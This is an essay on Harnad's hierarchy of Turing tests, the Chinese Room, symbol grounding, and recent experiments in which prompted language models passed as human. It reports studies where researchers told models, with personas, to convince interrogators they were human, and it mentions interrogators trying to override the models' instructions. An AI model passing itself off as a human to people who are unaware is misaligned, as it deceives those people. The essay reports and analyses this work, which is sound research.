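Researchers who compare a model's internal activity with a brain's need to decide how close a match to require. A perfect match would be too strict, since no two brains respond in exactly the same way. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather and colleagues (2025) propose that a model passes if its behavior matches and its internal activity resembles one brain's as closely as another brain's does. They call this degree of similarity between brains the ceiling. Harnad's T4 also compares internal activity, but he introduced it to ask what a mind requires, while Feather and colleagues ask whether a system is a good model of the brain.

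As a small example, suppose that researchers show four pictures to two animals and record how often the same kind of neuron fires in each. In brain A, it fires 10, 20, 30 and 40 times a second. They record brain B and two models in the same way, and compare each with brain A on two measures. The first is correlation, which is 1 when the responses rise and fall exactly in proportion. The second is the distance

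d = √[(x₁ − a₁)² + (x₂ − a₂)² + (x₃ − a₃)² + (x₄ − a₄)²],

where the a's are brain A's responses and the x's are the responses of brain B or a model. A smaller distance means a closer match.

| | Responses to the four pictures | Correlation with brain A | Distance from brain A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain B | 16, 30, 38, 48 | 0.99 | 16.2 |
| Model M | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1.00 | 54.8 |
| Model N | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 0.89 | 14.1 |

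To pass, a model must match brain A at least as well as brain B does. Model M passes on correlation but fails on distance, because it has the right pattern but fires twice as much as brain A. Model N has the opposite results, because its firing rates are about right but its responses to the first two pictures are identical, as are its responses to the last two.

Which model is better depends on what the researchers want to explain, so they have to choose a measure before they can compare the models with real brains. If they want to know how the animal tells the pictures apart, model N is worse, because its responses contain no information that distinguishes the first picture from the second. If they want to know how much energy the neuron uses, model M is worse, because firing takes energy.

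Real comparisons involve many neurons, which makes the choice harder. Every adult *C. elegans* hermaphrodite has the same 302 neurons, so biologists can compare a neuron in one worm with its counterpart in another. Mammals' brains do not correspond cell by cell, so researchers often predict each recorded neuron's response from a weighted combination of a model's units. With enough units, such a combination can fit almost anything. For example, four units that respond independently can exactly reproduce any set of responses to four pictures, even if the units have nothing to do with vision. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the weights with one set of pictures and testing them with another.

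The quality of the recordings also affects the result. Random errors in recording brain B would usually lower its measured correlation with brain A, but would not affect model N's. If they lowered brain B's correlation from 0.99 to 0.85, model N would pass with 0.89, even though it had not improved. Feather and colleagues therefore have good reason to insist on careful recordings.

The same standard would improve the tests that rely on human judges. In the fish experiment, every pair of videos contained one real shoal and one simulated shoal. Players might also have been able to tell real shoals of small fish from real shoals of large fish, since the large fish were better aligned. Including pairs of real shoals would have shown how much of the difference players noticed exceeded the ordinary variation between real shoals. Harel's experts might likewise learn to tell two real worm laboratories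 apart, perhaps because one kept its worms slightly warmer. It would be unfair to expect a computer to match either laboratory more closely than the two matched each other.

The researchers also have to decide which animals to compare and how closely a model must match them. Suppose they record three brains and find correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 between the three pairs, for an average of 0.85. A model whose correlation with each brain is 0.80 fails if it has to reach the average, but passes if it only has to do as well as the least similar pair. The choice of animals can also change the result. Closely related laboratory mice that grew up in similar cages may have unusually similar brains, which would set a standard so strict that a wild mouse might fail it.

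## A correspondent known only by its writing

In T2, judges see only what the candidate writes, just as someone might know a pen pal only from letters. They cannot record its brain or watch how it walks. T2 is still a much harder test than Turing's party game, because the letters can be about anything and can go on for decades.

Harnad thinks that Turing's presentation of the test as a party game has led people to mistake it for a trick, when passing it requires a real ability to correspond with anybody for a lifetime. He wants people as judges because they are practised at sensing what others think and feel, and may notice oddities that psychologists have not learned to measure.

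T2 restricts what goes into the candidate and what comes out, but not what happens in between. The candidate could be a digital computer, an analogue machine or a robot that communicates only in writing. In 2001 Harnad doubted that a computer alone could pass. A pen pal might enclose a photograph and ask about the blue object in it, and a machine without senses could not answer. Many language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now accept digital photographs. This question would no longer expose them, though a pen pal could still enclose the blue object itself.

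### Searle in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rules tell him which characters to send back based on the shapes of the ones he receives, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules would also have only the symbols and the rules, so he concludes that it would not understand Chinese either.

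Harnad supposes that the program could pass T2 in Chinese for a lifetime. He thinks Searle's argument works, but against a narrower position than Searle had in mind. Computationalists believe that any physical system running the right program has the same mental states. Searle is a physical system running the program, so if running it were enough to understand Chinese, he would understand it, but he can tell us that he doesn't.

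This gets around the other-minds problem. Nobody can become a computer or a rock to find out whether it feels anything, but computationalists make their claim about the program, and a person can run a program.

The argument does not work against a robot. Searle could do all of a robot's calculations, but its camera's response to light is not a calculation. He replied that the camera would only send him more symbols. But then he would be only one part of the robot, and his ignorance of Chinese would show little about the whole. Harnad therefore thinks Searle has refuted T2 only for candidates that do nothing but compute.

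Critics make a similar complaint about the original room. According to the systems reply, Searle is like one component of a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

A defender of the systems reply can say that memorising the program creates a second mind in Searle's head that understands Chinese. Harnad admits this is logically possible. But if we taught someone who could not read or count to go through the motions of solving quadratic equations, we would not expect a second person who understood them to appear in his head. Harnad adds that the known cases of multiple personality usually begin with abuse in early childhood, and that memorising meaningless symbols seems an unlikely cause.

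This answer depends on what seems plausible, which is hard to judge for a program of realistic size. Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and needs roughly two steps of arithmetic per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need more than 25,000 years to produce the first word. Computationalists who say that hardware is irrelevant can hardly object that Searle is too slow, but they can reasonably say that nobody knows what would happen in a head that could hold such a program.

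The two supposed minds would also contradict each other. Searle would say no if we asked him in English whether he understood the letters, but the reply would be yes if we asked in Chinese. Under T2, we normally treat a pen pal's letters as good evidence, so Harnad needs a reason to discount them here. He argues that nobody is in the room except Searle, which is what the defender of a second mind denies.

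### Learning a language from a dictionary

Harnad has another reason to doubt that a pure symbol system understands anything. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) gives two versions of an example in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. In the first, the learner already speaks another language. The task is very hard but perhaps possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by using what they knew about other languages and the world. In the second, the learner has no language at all, so no definition ever leads to a word they already understand.

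The solution is to learn some words without definitions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and then pick out a zebra at first sight. The child has grounded "horse" directly, by dealing with horses, and "zebra" indirectly, through other words.

A speaker may need few directly grounded words. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, 2016) treats dictionaries as networks that link each word to the words in its definition. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", a reader who knows "not" has to learn one of the pair some other way, and can then look up the other. Learning about 1% of a dictionary's words in some other way, or 500 out of 50,000, was enough to break every circle of this kind. A machine that has only ever dealt with text has no direct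 grounding for even those 500.

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, confines the problem to content words such as "cat", which refer to things in the world. A word like "if" refers to nothing, and a speaker who follows the rules for using it knows all there is to know about it. But he estimates that content words make up at least 95% of a language's vocabulary.

Grounding would not guarantee a mind either. A robot that fetched mugs on request would have connected the word "mug" with mugs. Harnad thinks understanding a sentence also feels like something, and we could not observe whether the robot felt it.

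### A reply for every letter

Block (1981) attacks the test differently in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines that programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. The machine always answers sensibly, but Block says it has no more intelligence than a toaster and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

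Nobody could build this machine. Suppose that the judge writes 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each. The number of things the judge could write is

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰⁰,

and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so every atom would have to store 10²⁰ entries. T2 would require a far larger table. A pen pal who sent one 100-word letter a week for fifty years would write 260,000 words, which would take 10²⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ entries.

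Block is attacking the view that being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly in conversation. A claim about what a word means has to cover every possible case, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it, and nobody has to build the machine. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Judging that requires looking inside the candidate, but in much less detail than T4 requires, since one can rule out a lookup table without comparing any neurons.

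The table's size also limits what the argument shows about real machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a machine small enough to exist could not pass a long enough test just by looking up stored replies, so a pass would be good evidence that it was doing something else. LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It may have memorised some passages, but it can't have stored a reply to every conversation, so it must get most of its answers from patterns that apply to many conversations. This does not show that the model understands what it writes, because a calculator also answers far more questions than it could store.

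### Language models in Turing's game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In each game, an interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The interrogators and the people they chatted with were 126 psychology students from one university and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

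Some of the language models received a short prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them some background, including recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a figure of about 50%.

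| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA's low scores are important because careless interrogators would have chosen it as the human half the time too. Some who did choose it thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

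Interrogators in the two five-minute studies chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time, more often than they should choose a perfect imitation. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the person 73% of the time. As with the simulated fish, judges could see a difference but misread it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes the related point that a machine's best possible score should be 50%. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also differ in how human they seem, and that the human witnesses might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. Games between two people, with interrogators who believed that one was a machine, would show how lopsided the results can be when no machine is involved.

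Researchers wrote the persona, which made a large difference. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that further training could build the same behavior into a model. Their reply is fair if the question is whether the finished system can pass. The reliance on a persona written by researchers matters more for T2, because a pen pal has to adapt to correspondents no researcher anticipated.

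The interrogators explored only a small part of what a person can write about. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, though the interrogators who did this may have been more skilful. Block's table would also need entries for nonsense, and the calculation above didn't count those.

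### More time and better-informed judges

Jones and Bergen tripled the time limit to fifteen minutes, and both models with a persona still passed. This is good evidence that the five-minute limit does not explain the earlier result. But even these longer chats typically had only 22 messages, while fifty years of weekly letters would come to 2,600. A correspondent that learned nothing after its training would also fall further behind the news each year unless somebody kept it informed.

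Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran longer games in Finnish, with no time limit. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than models had done in English, because it had presumably seen less Finnish, especially the everyday kind. To avoid writing a persona themselves, they gave the model a description of the game and had it write its own prompt. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The score is

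(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03,

where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 means that every judge was right.

The result is less decisive than it looks. With so few games, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36, and 0.36 would mean judges were correct about 68% of the time if nobody was undecided. The model counted as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, so a smaller experiment would have been easier to pass. Although the games were long, judges asked only about five questions on average, and had to answer another judge's questions at the same time.

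When the Finnish judges relied on slang, grammar or typing errors, they made more wrong identifications than right ones, apparently because they did not expect a machine to write colloquial Finnish. They did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They also set no time limit, and only one participant in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. Participants usually wanted more than five minutes, so the researchers suspect that short limits produced the earlier passes. Their use of an older model may explain more of the difference. GPT-4o, with only a short prompt, lost 79% of even its five-minute games against people, while models given a persona still passed in fifteen-minute games.

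Whether the judge takes part in the conversation also matters. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), judges who were shown finished conversations recognised machines as machines only 47% of the time. But judges who could put their own questions to a person and GPT-3.5 were right every time. Simple computer programs also did better than people at judging the same material. T2 counts only human judges, so a machine could in principle pass it even if statistical analysis could identify its writing as a machine's.

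Most of these judges were talking to strangers. A lifelong pen pal gradually stops being a stranger, and two experiments suggest how much harder the test could become as a result. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of a volunteer from ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Judges then ranked single replies by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred the best imitation's replies to the real ones. Seven friends ranked the real replies first more often than any imitation's.

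In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted live for up to ten minutes with the researcher and with an imitation based on ten years of messages. They chose the real person in 13 of 20 games, but would have needed 15 to show that they were probably not guessing. The conversations were about set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. T2 would allow questions about what one friend had given another for a birthday, but the rules of this game discouraged them because they would make it too easy.

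T2 does not require a machine to impersonate a particular person, so a machine that failed to convince someone's friends in these experiments could still pass T2. But a pen pal of twenty years could reread old letters and ask about details in them, such as what happened to the sister who moved to Norway. The machine would have to remember such details, or forget them as people do.

### Whether text can give words meaning

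Harnad's 2024 paper is mostly a dialogue with GPT-4, in which he tells the model that it does not understand what it writes and says that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding. In 2001 he had concluded that a program alone would either fail a lifetime of T2 or pass it without a mind. Language models make the second possibility easier to take seriously. At least for short exchanges, they are also some evidence against his suspicion that a machine would need a robot's abilities to write like a person.

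Harnad's explanation is that language models depend on the grounding of the people who wrote their training text. Those people had seen cats and mats, and the patterns in their sentences partly reflect how cats and mats behave. Harnad suggests that these patterns, which become useful only in enormous quantities of text, help make up for the model's lack of senses. Searle could still run the program by hand without understanding any of the words.

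Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the demand for reference in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. Someone who knows that a grandmother is a parent's mother, that she is older than her grandchildren and that everybody has had two knows a good deal about what "grandmother" means. A language model could learn such relations from text. The word "unicorn" seems to support their view, since it has meaning even though unicorns don't exist. Harnad can answer that "unicorn" gets its meaning from "horse" and "horn", which people have grounded directly.

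Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that reference matters, but think a language model can achieve it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they draw on theories that explain what an internal state is about by its history. For example, a state in a frog's brain is about flies if it responds to flies and evolved because responding to flies got frogs fed. After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further on people's ratings of its answers. If raters favor true answers, this training may preserve an internal state because it tracks some fact about the world, such as which city is a country's capital. That state would then be about the city, even though the model has had no direct contact with it.

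Harnad would probably say that the grounding comes from the people who rate the answers. But most people also know about Antarctica only from what others have told them. The disagreement is about whether a speaker must have grounded at least a few words through their own senses before testimony can ground the rest.

Mollo and Millière think that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model trained on pictures could connect "zebra" with photographs of zebras, but a stored photograph reaches the model as a list of numbers, and Searle could work through those too. Harnad might therefore agree about the pictures. He would disagree about the body, since he wants a system that can go up to a zebra and find out whether it was right.

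Judges may sometimes notice the lack of a body. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment in which rock climbers questioned a language model posing as a climber. It got the facts and the slang right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, by contrast, did especially badly when they asked about human experiences. Perhaps the difference is that climbers know details of fear on a rock face that few people have written down, whereas a great many people have written about common experiences such as love.

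### Learned signs of feeling

This abundance of writing creates a further problem for judging whether a machine feels anything, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Training on human text can lead a system to reproduce the signs that people use to recognise feeling, whether or not it has any, and without any intention to deceive.

Biologists look for such signs in animals. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave if the shell was of a kind they liked less. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which is hard to explain as a simple reflex. Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, ran a similar test on language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024).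 They told models playing for points that the highest-scoring choice would cause pain. Several models, including GPT-4o, mostly stopped choosing it once the stated pain was severe enough.

The same behavior is weaker evidence in the model than in the crab, because the crab has read nothing about pain. How much a sign should change our minds depends on how likely it would be without feeling:

odds after = odds before × P(sign if it feels) / P(sign if it does not).

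Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 10% chance that a crab or a language model feels pain. If the crab would show a sign of pain 90% of the time when it felt pain and 10% of the time when it did not, seeing the sign raises the chance to 50%. If the language model would show the sign 90% of the time either way, because its training text is full of people avoiding pain, the chance stays at 10%. Developers can also train a model to deny that it feels anything, and that denial would be just as uninformative.

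Harnad holds that discovering a pen pal was man-made would give us no reason to reconsider whether it had a mind. He seems right that the pen pal's origin doesn't matter, but how it learned to write might. If a machine had learned to describe grief by predicting millions of people's descriptions of it, we could explain its letters without supposing that it felt grief. Giving the machine a body would not solve this problem, since a robot could learn to wince from videos.

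Children also learn to talk about pain from other people, and nobody doubts them for it. But babies cry and pull away from hot things long before they can say that something hurts, so their words add to signs they did not copy. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested looking for something similar in machines by keeping an AI away from human talk about consciousness and seeing whether it comes up with such ideas by itself. This would be very difficult with language models, because they need enormous amounts of text and people mention feelings almost everywhere. A model that had never read about feelings would also probably fail T2, for example when somebody wrote to it about a funeral.

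## Nine artificial people who differ only inside

In T3, the pen pal has a body and has to act like a person as well as write like one. Harnad thinks we should ask for nothing more, and defends this view with a thought experiment in *Minds, Machines and Turing*.

In this thought experiment, you have nine close friends whom you have known for forty years. They write to you, go places with you, and cry when you hurt them. Today you learn that all nine are man-made. They all pass T3, but they are not all the same inside.

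| Group | Inner workings | Materials | If cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three T3 friends | Unlike ours | Unlike ours | They do not bleed |
| Three T4 friends | Like ours, so surgeons could swap parts between them and us | Synthetic | They bleed the wrong kind of blood |
| Three T5 friends | Like ours | The same molecules as ours | They bleed ordinary blood |

The three T5 friends differ only in which physicist helped design them. The physicists believed rival final theories of physics that all fit every observation but differ in their accounts of unobservable particles.

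Harnad asks which of the nine could safely lose their civil rights, and answers that none could. He thinks that, intuitively and morally, the differences between the groups matter no more to having a mind than the differences between the physicists' theories do. This comparison is weak because the T5 friends contain the same kinds of atoms whichever theory is true, whereas the T3 friends have something different in their heads.

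In practice, somebody would surely notice over forty years that three of the friends never bled when they cut themselves. Their makers could put red fluid under their skin, but people also get drunk, catch colds and fall asleep under anaesthetic. Harnad himself mentions that a kick to the left side of the head, but not the right, can leave a person speechless. The more of these reactions T3 includes, the more of our insides a T3 robot has to imitate. Robert French argues in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that even a rigorous written test would require a human life and a body essentially identical to ours. If he is right, the T3 friends could not exist as Harnad describes them.

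### The argument for T3

Harnad does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. People judge whether other people have minds by what they do, without scanning their brains.
2. Natural selection also acted only on what our ancestors could do, because it could not detect feelings either.
3. Some internal details must matter to having a mind and others must not, but nothing tells us which are which.
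4. We trust an internal sign of a mind only because it has gone together with certain behavior in the past.
5. T3 therefore decides whether we should credit something with a mind, and neuroscience helps only in building something that passes.

The first step is true of everyday life, but there are no T3 robots in it. Shopkeepers accept coins that look and feel right because nearly all such coins come from the mint. If they learned that a third of these coins came from somewhere else, they would have reason to weigh them.

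Turing had accused his critics of applying a double standard to people and machines. Schweizer (2012), in *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?*, replies that this is a double standard only if the evidence is equally good in both cases. He thinks conversation alone gives us much less evidence about a machine than we have about people. A T3 robot would come closer to providing the evidence we have about people, and he proposes questioning it at length about what its experiences are like. If its answers held up, he thinks the only apparent reason left to deny that it had experiences would be that it differs from us inside.

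Whether this is a good ground depends on what we know about other people. My neighbour and I inherited the same kind of brain from the same ancestors, so if my feelings depend on some detail of my brain, my neighbour's brain almost certainly has it too. The philosopher Larry Hauser, in *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), objects that this kind of reasoning generalises from a single case, and that I do not know which feature of my brain matters.

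Neither objection seems decisive. Someone who learned that their own kidneys filter blood could reasonably expect the same of other people's, because human organs are so alike. I also don't need to know which feature matters if my neighbour shares nearly all of mine. A T3 robot shares far fewer, so not knowing which one matters leaves more doubt about the robot. Shared ancestry therefore gives us some evidence about other people that we lack about T3 robots, but mainly because it makes people similar inside, and a T5 friend would be similar inside without it.

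The second step shows that natural selection had no better test for minds than we do, but it doesn't show that the test is good. Selection favored blood that carried oxygen well, and our blood is red only because the molecule that carries it contains iron. Octopus blood is blue because its molecule contains copper instead. If feeling came with neurons as redness comes with iron, it could have evolved without being selected for, and a robot that did everything we do without neurons might not feel anything.

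### Not knowing which details matter

In the third step, Harnad moves from not knowing which internal details matter to leaving them all out of the test. Suppose you are certain that you have a mind. To use invented numbers, you think there is a 60% chance that having a mind requires only T3 capacities, a 25% chance that it also requires neural activity like ours, and a 15% chance that it requires our molecules as well. You should be 60% confident that a T3 friend has a mind, 85% confident about a T4 friend, and certain about a T5 friend. You have more evidence about some friends than others, even though you do not know which details matter. Someone who agreed with Chalmers that experience depends on fine-grained functional organisation would be more than 85% confident about the T4 friend.

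Harnad could answer that no observation will ever correct these numbers, since all nine friends behave like people. That is a good reason not to take the numbers too seriously, but it is an equally good reason not to treat T3 as decisive, which would mean replacing the 60% with 100%.

He has also suggested that T3 would act as a filter, because builders would have to include every internal detail that a robot needed to behave like a person but could leave out the rest. T3 would miss anything that mattered to feeling but didn't affect behavior, though Harnad would point out that every other test might miss it too.

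His example for the fourth step is a patient in a coma who seems brain-dead except for activity in the red nucleus, a small structure in the midbrain. A doctor would have reason to think the patient was conscious if earlier patients with the same activity had woken up and repeated what people had said at their bedside. Without those reports, the doctor would not know what the activity meant.

Harnad is right that the sign depends on past behavior. But once doctors have established the link, they can use the sign to overrule the present behavior of this patient, who would fail every outward test, so T3 is no longer the only criterion.

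A T3 robot without the sign might still have a mind. The robot has no red nucleus, so the missing activity is no more informative than a missing pulse in a jellyfish, which has no heart. The nine friends would still differ in one practical way. If they all fell into comas, doctors could look for the usual signs in the T4 and T5 friends but would not know what to look for in the other three.

The fifth step is sensible advice for engineers. Harnad allows that a machine that carries out one operation at a time might be unable to pass T3, or that serotonin, a chemical neurons use to signal to each other, might be essential. Brain research could then save the builders a lot of time, and T3 would still show whether they had reproduced what people can do. The earlier steps show that T3 may be the best test we have when we cannot interpret what we find inside, but not that a robot that passed it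 would feel anything.

### The cost of a mistake

Harnad's verdict on civil rights may be right even if T3 does not settle who has a mind. He points out that nobody suffers if physicists are wrong about an unobservable particle. If we wrongly decide that a friend feels nothing, the mistake matters a great deal to the friend.

Let p be the probability that a friend has a mind, H the harm of taking rights away from a friend who has one, and C the cost of leaving rights with a friend who does not. Taking the rights away does less expected harm only if

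pH < (1 − p)C, which means p < C / (C + H).

If H is 99 times as large as C, p has to be below 1%. A friend would keep their rights whether you thought them 60% or 5% likely to have a mind. All nine friends could therefore deserve the same treatment even though the evidence about them differed.

Harnad comes close to conceding this in a footnote about the pen pal. Although he accepts Searle's Chinese Room argument, he expects that most of us would hesitate to switch off a lifelong pen pal that turned out to be a computer, even if its program moved to a different computer every day. He explains this partly by the unequal consequences of the two possible mistakes, and adds that some people dislike switching off even virtual plants. If we hesitate where Harnad sees little reason to believe in a mind, our hesitation over the nine friends is poor evidence that they have minds.

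The two possible mistakes would be equally bad if you had to choose which of two equally dear friends, one T3 and one T5, to save from a burning house. If you think T3 equivalence is enough to settle who has a mind, you should toss a coin. If you would save the T5 friend because you are surer that friend can feel the fire, you are treating internal details as evidence of a mind, even if you would never take away the T3 friend's right to vote.

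### Hauser's three charges

Harnad had argued for the robotic test, which he called the "Total Turing Test", in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). Hauser replied in a 1993 paper. In 2001 a referee asked Harnad to respond to three of Hauser's criticisms, and he did so in another footnote.

Harnad suspects that only a system with a robot's abilities could pass T2. One criticism is that T3 is unnecessary if he is right, because passing T2 would already show that a system has those abilities. If he is wrong, a system could understand language without them, and failing T3 would not rule out that understanding.

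Harnad answers that T3 would be useful even if he is right, because engineers would have to build the robotic abilities anyway, and judges would have more chances to detect a failure in a robot than in a pen pal. If he is wrong, a program might pass T2 by computation alone, and Searle's Chinese Room argument would show that it understood nothing. Harnad's position is consistent, but in the second case it depends entirely on Searle's argument, as Hauser noted.

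Hauser also asks how T3 can be better evidence of a mind than T2 if, as Harnad wrote in 1991, there is no evidence that anyone else has a mind. Harnad replies that T3 is a better guide for people trying to build a system with our capacities. He adds that we can never have positive evidence of consciousness in anyone but ourselves, although failing the test could count as negative evidence.

This last answer does not work if evidence means anything that should change our confidence. The probability that a candidate has a mind before the test is an average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure:

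P(mind) = P(mind | pass) × P(pass) + P(mind | fail) × P(fail).

Suppose that half of all candidates pass and that we start with a 50% chance that a candidate has a mind. If a failure lowers this to 10%, a pass must raise it to 90%, because the two have to average 50%. So if a failure is evidence against a mind, a pass must be evidence for one. Harnad may only mean that a pass is never direct evidence or proof. Hauser could accept that, since he thinks a pass is strong evidence but not proof.

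The remaining criticism concerns Harnad's claim that Searle's argument does not work against a robot. Harnad reasoned that if Searle received only the output of the robot's camera, he would be only one part of the robot. Harnad added that if Searle looked at the objects himself, he would see them.

Hauser thinks there is a third possibility, that Searle might do the machine's seeing without any visual experience. This would resemble blindsight, a condition in which some people with brain damage can correctly answer questions about things in front of them while saying that they see nothing. If the lack of experience counts against T3, the test is no safer from Searle's argument than T2. If it doesn't, because unconscious seeing is still seeing, then Searle in the Chinese Room might also understand Chinese unconsciously.

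Harnad's argument is stronger here. Searle can draw conclusions about the computer from his own experience only because computationalists say that its hardware is irrelevant. Nobody says this about a robot's eyes and hands, so if Searle used his own eyes without experiencing anything, we would learn nothing about a robot with different eyes. But this answers only one objection to T3, and does not show that a robot that passes can see in Harnad's sense.

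Hauser would rather give up the idea that a mind is essentially private experience than admit that he cannot know whether other people have minds. Giving up that idea would make the nine friends easy to judge, since they all talk and act like people. But it would also set aside whether they feel pain when they cry, which is what many of us would most want to know about them.

### Robots that invent a language

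All nine friends speak a language that human beings invented. Schweizer (1998), in *The Truly Total Turing Test*, argues that this makes T3 too weak, because it tests only whether an individual robot can fit into a way of life that a different kind of creature has already developed. He proposes asking instead whether that kind of robot could have developed such a way of life itself. A community of the robots would have to start in the surroundings our ancestors had before they could talk, and produce its own language and culture.

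He returned to the proposal in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test* (2012), where he compares a T3 robot to a chess program. The program may beat every human player, but people came up with the idea of playing games, invented chess and wrote the program. A robot might likewise pass T3 because its designers knew exactly what kind of society it would have to fit into.

Schweizer also relies on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's theory of meaning. Most people can talk about gold even though they could not tell it from a similar-looking mineral such as chalcopyrite. Their word "gold" still refers to the metal because they belong to a community that has dealt with it and includes experts who can identify it. So what people mean, and even what they believe, depends partly on their community. A robot with English installed at the factory would not yet belong to such a community.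 Schweizer accepts that it might become a member after years among English speakers, but says the contents of its thoughts would still depend partly on a human culture.

No human being invents a language alone either, which is why Schweizer tests kinds rather than individuals. But it is unclear why the abilities of a kind should settle whether one of its members has a mind. A girl with a rare mutation might learn English as easily as any other child, and biologists might then discover that a population with her mutation could never have invented a language. We would hardly conclude that she didn't understand what she was saying, let alone that she felt no pain.

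Schweizer's conclusion is more plausible if it is about ability. He writes that a robot whose kind failed the test would not be intelligent "in a manner fully comparable with human beings". The T4 and T5 friends would presumably pass, since their brains work as ours do and creatures with such brains have already invented languages, so only the T3 friends would be in doubt.

Testing them would be difficult. Schweizer notes that the human evidence took tens of thousands of years to appear, and suggests simulating communities of robots at high speed. A test with real robots might not take as long, because a language can develop faster than that. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new sign language within a few decades after schools brought them together in the late 1970s, although they lived among people who already had a language.

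### Animals and Martians

A cat or a baby would fail T3. Lőrincz and Szirtes, in *Towards a theory of consciousness*, argue that T3 and T4 are inherently human-centred, and that passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. They mention children who cannot talk yet, and patients who wake from a coma and describe experiences they had while they could not be tested. They also point out that a few monkeys have learned some American Sign Language signs, but that the tests cannot show whether simpler primates are conscious.

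French compares the written test to a strength test involving a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody would pass. Hauser adds that a strict reading of T3 would exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Harnad advises modelling the normal case first, but Hauser doubts that there is one, because nobody can do most of the things that people can do, and by a dog's standards all of us might count as having no sense of smell.

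Harnad does not think that animals lack minds. He allows each species its own hierarchy of tests, and chooses the human one because we are most confident about minds in our own species. In the blog post *Propositionality*, he writes that dogs perceive, know and want things, although they cannot think in sentences. Another post on the blog repeats his view that a robot with lifelong T3 capacity would be able to feel, and says that engineers will have to begin with the abilities we share with other animals.

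These views fit Harnad's argument for T3 less well than they seem to. In 2001 he wrote that he thinks all animals with nervous tissue have minds, and that he is a vegetarian for this reason. Nervous tissue is an internal detail. A hydra, a tiny freshwater polyp, has nerve cells and a Venus flytrap does not, though both catch prey that touches them. Harnad could say that he trusts nervous tissue because it goes together with intelligent behavior in other animals, as in the case of the comatose patient. But then he is using a creature's insides to judge whether it has a mind when its behavior leaves the matter open.

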